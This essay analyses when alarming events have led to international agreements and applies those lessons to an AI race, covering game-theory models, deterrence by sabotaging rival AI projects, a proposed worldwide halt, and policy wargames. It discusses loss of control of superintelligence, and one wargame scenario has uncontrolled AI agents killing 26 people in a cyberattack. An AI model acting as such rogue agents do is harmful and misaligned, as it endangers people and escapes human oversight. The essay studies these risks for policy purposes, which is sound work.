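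In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years, and members had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out.

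*When have warning shots led to international agreements*, an essay in the AI and geopolitics newsletter The Option Space, treats the ozone hole as a *warning shot*, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid without itself being a global catastrophe. It argues that the ozone hole led to an agreement because nearly everything else was in place: a United Nations body to run the talks, a framework treaty, political support, and profitable substitutes developed by DuPont, the largest CFC maker.

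DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes for CFCs around 1980. In 1986 it announced that it could have some in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol therefore came before most of the substitutes, and it helped bring them about by guaranteeing a market.

When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Researchers were still flying through it to collect the decisive measurements that August and September, and they announced their first results two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss rather than on the hole. The hole surely did make the public and politicians more willing to listen.

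The Montreal Protocol later became much stricter. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that members review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, technology and costs. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved that deadline to 1996.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

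In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Letters between their leaders took hours to encode, send and translate, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had his final offer read out on the radio.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It used a pair of teleprinter links, not the red telephone of popular imagination, and was working by the end of August. An American disarmament proposal of April 1962 had already called for faster communication. The agreement required very little of either side and did not restrict any weapon.

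The test ban was harder to achieve. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Public fear of fallout grew, and in October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests.

The negotiators disagreed mainly about how to catch a country that cheated. Both sides could detect explosions in the air or under water from far away, but their instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders regarded such inspections as a cover for spying. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and British offered a treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors, but the Soviet Union turned it down.

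After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union first resumed talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans would not accept fewer than seven. In May 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was not hopeful. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow worked out the text between 15 and 25 July. The treaty closely resembled the offer he had rejected a year earlier.

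The proposal had hardly changed, so the crisis probably changed how much the leaders wanted an agreement. It is hard to tell how much the crisis mattered, because the leaders also had other reasons to agree. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, so stopping would set them back less. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and parents in many countries were worried about radioactive strontium in milk.

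The treaty sharply reduced fallout but not the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

### The Baruch Plan

Alarm about atomic weapons was at least as high in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, opened its first meeting on 14 June by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

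Baruch's proposal went further than anything states had seriously considered for other weapons. It built on a report by consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who believed inspectors alone could never stop a determined government from diverting uranium to bombs. An international authority would therefore own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, and would license or inspect the rest. The United States would hand over its bombs at a later stage. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

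Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, emphasize that each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium reserves and their scientific progress, both unknown to the Americans. The plan required them to reveal both before the United States had given up anything. The Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their arsenal before anyone had a reliable way to find hidden weapons.

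The commission held 82 meetings in 28 weeks, according to Time. On 30 December it approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, according to the Department of Energy.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko, who concluded 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not either. Many American officials were also lukewarm about the plan, because they saw the bomb as a cheap way to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army and expected the United States to be the only country with one for years.

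Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing one obstacle would not have saved the plan. Some obstacles were avoidable, such as Baruch's fixation on the veto. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto. A deeper problem was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet Union was weak and what to bomb. An American government had been alarmed enough to propose giving up its monopoly, but the two sides still did not trust the same inspectors.

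### Scientists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to take a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut and add DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. In 1971, colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

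By 1973 the technique, known as recombinant DNA, had become easy enough that many laboratories could soon use it. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and it formed a committee led by Berg. On 26 July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, though no law required them to.

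In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made it easier to reach agreement in four days.

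A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, met for the first time the day after the conference. On 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter, the NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies did not have to follow them. Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Once years of experiments had produced no known harm, the NIH began to loosen the rules.

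This case is unusual because nothing had gone wrong. The people best placed to judge the danger were the ones who warned of it. They could stop their work at once because few laboratories were involved and no company yet had a product to lose. The government was slower, but it needed no new law because it could attach conditions to its grants.

### Nine days after Dolly

On 23 February 1997 a British newspaper revealed that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned an adult sheep. They had taken an egg, removed its nucleus and replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from the sheep's udder. The lamb, Dolly, was already seven months old. Many people immediately asked whether the method would work on humans.

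President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission for advice the next day and gave it 90 days to report. On 4 March, before the commission had reported, he told federal agencies not to spend money on cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily.

Clinton could act within days because he was instructing agencies he already directed. Most of the restriction also existed before Dolly. He had told the NIH in 1994 not to pay for creating human embryos for research, and Congress had since barred the health department from funding certain embryo research. His new order closed the remaining gaps by covering other agencies and embryos meant for implantation, but it stopped no known project.

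A ban that applied to everyone was much harder to pass. In June the commission recommended that Congress ban the cloning of babies, with the ban to expire after three to five years unless renewed. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but members disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives passed bills banning both in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill.

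European governments were quicker to agree on a binding text. On 12 January 1998, less than 11 months after the news about Dolly, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning, and 19 countries signed it that day. The treaty supplemented a bioethics convention that the council had finished preparing before the news came out.

### Five proposed conditions

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

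- an institution that has technical expertise and that rival governments trust to convene them
- clear evidence of what caused the event
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that states can adopt quickly

The essay derives them from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone treaty and COVID-19, so we would expect them to fit those cases. The Cuban missile crisis, the Baruch Plan and cloning are a fairer test, because the essay mentions the first only briefly and does not discuss the other two.

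Having the IAEA already in place clearly helped after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union was a member, the agency's staff had both nuclear and legal expertise, and *The Option Space* argues that a new forum would have needed years to win the trust of both sides. Fischer notes in *Looking back* that when Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, he wanted it mainly to shrink American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, so its usefulness in 1986 was partly luck.

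But the IAEA also existed at the time of Three Mile Island. The World Health Organization existed throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, yet its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join. Three governments finished the test ban among themselves in Moscow, without depending on an institution to draft it. An institution probably matters more when dozens of states have to agree than when a few powerful ones do.

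Clear evidence of the cause looks like the weakest of the five conditions. It was not enough after Three Mile Island, or after Hiroshima, where the cause was never in doubt. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, though there was already a well-supported theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. This suggests that negotiators need a credible account of the danger more than proof of what caused a particular event.

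Chernobyl harmed other countries and Three Mile Island did not, but cross-border harm does not explain the cloning treaty, which followed an event that harmed nobody, or the hotline, which followed a crisis that did not lead to war. A danger that several governments believe they share seems to be enough to produce an agreement. Even a real disaster may add little if treaties already exist. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which led Germany to close reactors within a week, IAEA members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

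In most of the successful cases, a solution was already available. Negotiators had guidelines to work from after Chernobyl and an old draft of the test ban. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed even though diplomats had two detailed proposals, because neither was acceptable to both sides without mutual trust. The test ban succeeded once negotiators dropped the part that needed inspectors. A solution is therefore ready for rivals only if each side can check that the other is complying, or has no need to check.

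Political alignment fits every case as an explanation, but it is mostly apparent only in hindsight. Two months before the test ban, Kennedy saw little hope for it, and in the spring of 1987 some members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet were still fighting strong limits on CFCs. Political support can sometimes be measured in advance, though. Stalin's order of August 1945 to build a bomb was good evidence that he would not agree to give one up, but the designers of the Baruch Plan could not use it because it was secret.

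The Option Space calls its conditions a rough map rather than a predictive model. That seems right, since they are more useful for identifying what might block an agreement than for predicting one.

### How little the quick agreements asked for

The five conditions leave out how much an agreement requires its signatories to give up, which may explain as much about speed as any of them. After Chernobyl, states promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The hotline needed only some equipment and operators. The test ban prohibited atmospheric tests, which signatories could move underground. Clinton's order withheld money for cloning people, though nobody was known to be spending it on that. The Baruch Plan would have required governments to hand over their most powerful weapon, or give up the chance of having it, and was never adopted.

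Eight cases are too few to prove that states reach agreements faster when the agreements require little of them, but the negotiations provide some direct evidence. Khrushchev accepted a test ban only in its narrower form, and the experts who met after Chernobyl weakened the duty to help before they finished.

The Montreal Protocol is the main exception, because it imposed real costs on a large industry. It was also the slowest of the successes, and its first version only halved the use of the main CFCs.

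After the Chernobyl explosion, states took much longer to agree on the safety of reactors than on warning one another about accidents. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion. It covers civilian power plants on land and requires each country to regulate them, but it sets no penalties. Members report on their own plants every three years and question one another about the reports. Chernobyl has still become a popular precedent for quick cooperation, and Chatham House (2026) cites it in arguing that an AI crisis could create a narrow opening for agreement.

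## Why the same alarm can lead to restraint or to a race

Alarm makes governments act faster, but it doesn't determine whether they choose restraint or a race. After Chernobyl, governments that distrusted one another agreed on two treaties within five months. After the first Soviet atomic test, American scientists and generals gave Truman opposite advice, and he chose to build the hydrogen bomb. If a foreign laboratory seemed close to building a very powerful AI system, one official might conclude that nobody should build it, and another that their own country had to build it first.

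### A game for two states

An invented example shows how small a difference in beliefs can change the choice. Two states can each *race* to build a very powerful AI system or *hold* back, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative and stand for how much a state values each outcome:

- If both hold, each gets 6.
- If one races and the other holds, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2.
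- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages 6.
- If there is a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, both get −100, whoever caused it.

Let q be the chance of catastrophe that a state expects if only one side races, and p the chance it expects if both do. Racing alone yields 10 with probability 1 − q and −100 with probability q, so its expected payoff is 10 − 110q. The same calculation gives 2 − 102q for holding against a racer and 6 − 106p for racing against one.

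| Beliefs | If the other holds | If the other races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2%, p = 5% | Hold 6, race 7.8 | Hold −0.04, race 0.7 | Race in either case |
| q = 5%, p = 6% | Hold 6, race 4.5 | Hold −3.1, race −0.36 | Do what the other does |
| q = 5%, p = 10% | Hold 6, race 4.5 | Hold −3.1, race −4.6 | Hold in either case |

The top row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.7, although they would get 6 if both held back. In the bottom row, a second racer adds so much danger that when one state races, the other does better to hold back and lose the race.

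The middle row is a *trust dilemma*. Both states would rather hold, but neither wants to hold alone, so each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these numbers, a state should hold if it is at least 65% sure that the other will.

Racing against a state that holds back is worthwhile only while q, the risk of an AI catastrophe, is below about 3.6%. Nobody can estimate that risk so precisely, so two competent advisers could read the same evidence and recommend opposite policies.

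The two states may also have different beliefs. A government with the beliefs in the top row will race whatever its rival does. A rival with the beliefs in the middle row would prefer that both hold back, but it will race too if it knows it faces such a government. A warning that convinces only one government may therefore fail to stop either.

Fear of the rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose a state has the beliefs in the bottom row but thinks losing would mean subjugation, worth −50 instead of 2. The value of holding against a racer falls to −52.5, while the value of racing against one falls only to −28. The state now wants to race if its rival does, even though its estimate of the technology's danger has not changed.

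The game leaves out a good deal:

- **Verification.** Satellites and inspectors can increase trust, or reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In the game each state chooses once, without checking anything.
- **Domestic politics.** A government contains people who disagree, and a president facing an election may care about looking strong.
- **Private firms.** Companies already build the most advanced AI. A government can join a race by leaving them alone, but to hold back it has to stop them.

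Other models add choices. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) at first treats the American–Chinese contest as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

### The case for winning

Advocates of a race are mostly thinking of *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect the first state that has it to gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also forecast a state AI project, as predicting that superintelligence would bring "complete dominance" over states without it.

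If he is right, the case for racing is strong. Rival governments can see what superintelligence would give them, so at least one will probably try to build it. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden project with enough certainty for a country to risk its survival on their findings. American restraint would then affect only who gets superintelligence first, and a democracy would probably use it better than a dictatorship. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of that time to work on safety, while a country level with its rival could not slow down without falling behind.

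Versions of this argument have reached influential people. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Katzke and Futerman note that most American politicians at the time had the more modest goal of a general technological lead over China.

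A government can believe superintelligence is dangerous and still race to build it. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. If the United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement reduced the 20% risk to below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

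The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument, because Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before the Americans built their factories. The hydrogen bomb is a better one, since the Soviet Union would probably have built it whatever Truman did.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the military premise for the sake of argument. They also assume, as the case for racing must, that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should prefer an agreement to a race, for three reasons.

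One risk is war. A nuclear-armed state that expects a rival to neutralize its deterrent has a reason to attack, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. It would have to attack before the rival finished because, by assumption, nothing could deter the rival afterwards.

Secrecy would not let the United States gain a lead safely. If Chinese spies can copy the American work, the United States gains no lead, and if they cannot, China has more reason to use force. That danger would disappear if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

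Another danger of a race is losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, and none would gain a decisive military advantage. Expecting such an advantage therefore implies expecting a sudden jump in ability, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that failure is. They argue only that anyone who believes AI could give a state a decisive advantage should also consider loss of control more likely.

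A government that kept control of superintelligence could threaten its own country's democracy. The few people in command of a system that could defeat any foreign army would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A rushed, secret project would leave little time to design checks on their power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation fits only the version given here.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. They therefore believe that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

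That conclusion depends heavily on setting the payoff for cooperating alone at 0. Katzke and Futerman's model treats being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome for a state, so this payoff should arguably be far lower. If it is −100, a state needs to be about 93% sure that the other side will cooperate. If mutual racing is also much worse than they assume, say −50, the figure is still 86%. The military premise makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes being cheated more harmful, and Katzke and Futerman give this second effect too little weight.

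Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that cheating could be detected. Arms control tends to fail when inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military secrets. It works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

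Companies are pursuing superintelligence as a business, which makes a ban hard to verify. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from the next commercial model, which may use the same chips, buildings and staff.

A government can also accept the paper's conclusion without goodwill towards its rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

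### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to interfere with a state that tries to dominate the world through AI, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to interfere with a state's bid for AI dominance whether it succeeds or fails, because every country is in danger if the state loses control of its AI, and the others are at its mercy if it keeps control. Rivals can respond in ways that range from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual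 assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They want governments to make the stand-off safer by telling each other how they would respond to particular actions, building data centres far from cities and giving outsiders some view into them. States would still compete in ways that fall short of a bid for dominance, such as making their own chips and adopting AI-enabled weapons. States would also work to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

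The history of sabotage supports the claim only in part. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither country attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. It also didn't attack the Soviet programme during the four years when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, though it knew little about where to strike.

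Punishment is also harder to time under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, because states would be punishing progress, which comes in small steps, rather than an attack, which is hard to miss. A government would have to decide which training run justified punishment, and its rival might reasonably disagree.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the arrangement also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. Training that uses many thousands of advanced chips is probably visible and vulnerable enough, but that could change.

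A race could also worsen existing dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces most advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

### An agreed halt

MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before most governments noticed them. Its team thinks companies are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that the default result is human extinction. If they are right, there is nothing to gain from winning the race to build it, because the winner would die too.

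The team proposes an agreement in two stages. Countries would first build an *off switch*, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They would later use it for a worldwide *halt* on the most advanced development until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. Governments could build the off switch without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

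*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates this plan against three alternatives. "Light touch" means private development with little regulation, and "lock-in" means lasting harm to how the world is governed, such as a permanent dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
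| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that follow largely from the MIRI team's view that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. The low ratings for the halt also seem to depend on it working. If it failed, the country that cheated best could end up ahead. The team describes a halt as difficult to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI, and not a complete strategy.

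Other supporters of restraint find enforcement the hardest part to accept. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the race would be enough to make states comply. Yudkowsky's position is harsher, but it allows for a government that does not believe the warnings and so would not be afraid.

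The halt also faces the problem of the Baruch Plan, in which neither side would take the first big risk. An off switch might ease this problem because governments could monitor one another before any of them gave up a project.

### Where the arguments part

Much of the disagreement is over whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain lasting military dominance. AI might instead spread through the world's economies as electricity did. In that case a country could come second without disaster, and rivals would have little reason to bomb one another. *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to people who believe that being first would bring such dominance. An official who doesn't believe this can oppose a race for superintelligence and still want faster AI development in hospitals and factories.

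The chance of losing control of a superintelligence matters just as much, but the evidence on it is poor. No state has built one, so there is no accident record like the one for reactors or aircraft. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% will not agree on policy, however much they trust China.

The dispute over verification is the most practical of these, because governments can test inspection methods before they agree on anything else. A country could find out fairly soon whether it can locate large stocks of chips and tell what they are being used for. If the methods work, that would weaken the argument that a treaty is naive. If they fail, that would weaken the case for an agreed halt, and also for MAIM, since it too relies on seeing what rivals are doing.

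Specialists do not agree on when the danger would be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the worst risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and prepare for hostile uses of AI, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops, instead of choosing between winning the race and slowing it. Much of that preparation would be useful under any of the other strategies, but it would do little against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

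### A shock and a faction

Which of these arguments prevails in a crisis may have little to do with their merits. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) draws this conclusion from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, though Buck disclaims expertise on the war.

George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and his senior officials were divided. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power to topple hostile governments. Secretary of State Colin Powell was wary of acting without allies, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, focused on Russia and China. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank whose outlook Cheney and Rumsfeld shared, had advocated a change of government in Iraq since the late 1990s. No group dominated until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

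Iraq had nothing to do with the September 11 attacks, and 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi. But the attacks seemed to confirm the general view of Cheney's group that the world was dangerous and America should use its strength. Cheney was also terrified that terrorists would next use biological or other weapons that could kill millions. Buck believes that the administration would never have invaded Iraq otherwise, and that officials rather than the public drove the decision.

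The United States went to war in Afghanistan, where the attackers' leaders were based, within 26 days of the September 11 attacks. It invaded Iraq more than 17 months later. The fast response was aimed at the people responsible, while the faction that turned the shock to its own purpose needed much longer.

An AI disaster might likewise lead to measures that hardly address what went wrong. Buck suggests that an extreme case of misuse could empower people whose main worry is AI taking over. A reader's comment on the essay gives a contrasting example. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train an excellent model with less computing power. Many people argued that this made each chip more valuable and made limits on selling chips to China more important. The commenter thinks the news probably strengthened opponents of such limits anyway, because it made the Biden administration's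 policy look feckless.

Iraq shows that clear plans made before a crisis may not be enough, although a reader argued in another comment that investing in them is the main lesson. The State Department had organized a large study of how to run the country after Saddam Hussein, but the Pentagon, which was in charge of the occupation, largely ignored it. The faction that won had a goal and powerful allies, while the people with the more detailed plan lacked influence with the president and did not control the operation.

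Iraq is a single case, and the rise of one faction may not fully explain the war. One reader objected that the essay ignores oil, and the United States had also been in conflict with Iraq for more than a decade. The analogy gives no clear forecast for AI either, because Congress has a recommendation for a crash programme and MIRI has a design for a halt. Which proposal gains from a shock probably depends on who is in office and whom they blame.

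### Crisis games

Researchers have tried to observe such choices by having people role-play them. RAND's Day After exercises simulate a meeting of the president's most senior national security advisers. Ten to 16 players spend two hours on a fictional crisis that is set 12 to 18 months in the future and takes an unexpected turn halfway through. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now mentions hundreds of simulations.

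One scenario resembles the two-state game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures.

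In another scenario, the choice depended on whom the players blamed. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times and reported the results in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). In the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. Players said that if China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and players in all four sessions then said cooperation, including with China, was vital.

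The same deaths could have led towards war or a joint emergency response, depending on what investigators found in the first week. Players wanted a private channel to Beijing and better tools for tracing AI attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating infected data centres.

Other sessions raised questions that the two-state game does not cover. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), 119 people took part in ten exercises about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them, and their highest priority was detecting outbreaks better.

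*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a company that the players' own government had funded. Restraining the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, and the players had to rely on the company's account of the risks. Then a rival released a similar model that anyone could download and run, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

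*Intelligence Rising*, the longest-running of these games, produced the bleakest results. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies over several years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, academics, and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 of the games had some players with expertise in AI or its governance.

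When research was public, the companies nearly always raced. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and even then players often cheated. The best outcomes usually required years of building trust and an agreement with strong verification. The facilitators came to believe that such an agreement must guarantee the survival of both democratic and undemocratic governments, because a state that expects to lose its independence may prefer to fight.

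These games are weak evidence of what governments would do, partly because players can't lose a real war or election. The players are not a fair sample of decision-makers either. In the four sessions about the rogue AI, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former American officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same session. RAND's summaries mostly describe what players discussed, without counting how many favoured each option. The scenarios also specify facts that would be disputed in a real crisis, such as whether a rogue AI was responsible. Girven describes the aim of the games as preparedness rather than prediction.

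*Intelligence Rising* also has problems as evidence. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had helped design the game, and they decided during play whether many of the teams' actions succeeded. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also built the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not plan ahead, so governments were slow partly because of the rules. Many players came from circles that already worried about an AI race, and they may have acted on arguments they had read. Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their claim that a losing state might attack, but the games are not independent evidence for it.

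In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety. No team accepted, though many of the players knew and cared about the risks, so this result is harder to explain by their opinions. The rules rewarded winning, which may account for some of it, but real companies and governments would also be under pressure to win. The result is evidence against the hope that a country with a lead would use it to improve safety.

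## How governments have reacted to AI alarms since 2016

Since 2016 governments have faced several real alarms about AI, though none followed a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The table covers three from before 2026. It also lists who had to obey each measure, because a government can announce a non-binding measure within two days.

| Alarm | Response | Days | Who had to obey | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
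| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | South Korea announces AI funding | 2 | Nobody | Acceleration |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | China adopts a national AI plan | 480 | Ministries and provinces | Acceleration |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | China issues rules for generative AI | 222 | Companies serving the Chinese public | Mostly restraint |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | US executive order | 334 | Federal agencies, and developers under one reporting rule | Both |
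| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | 15 | Federal agencies | Restraint |

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

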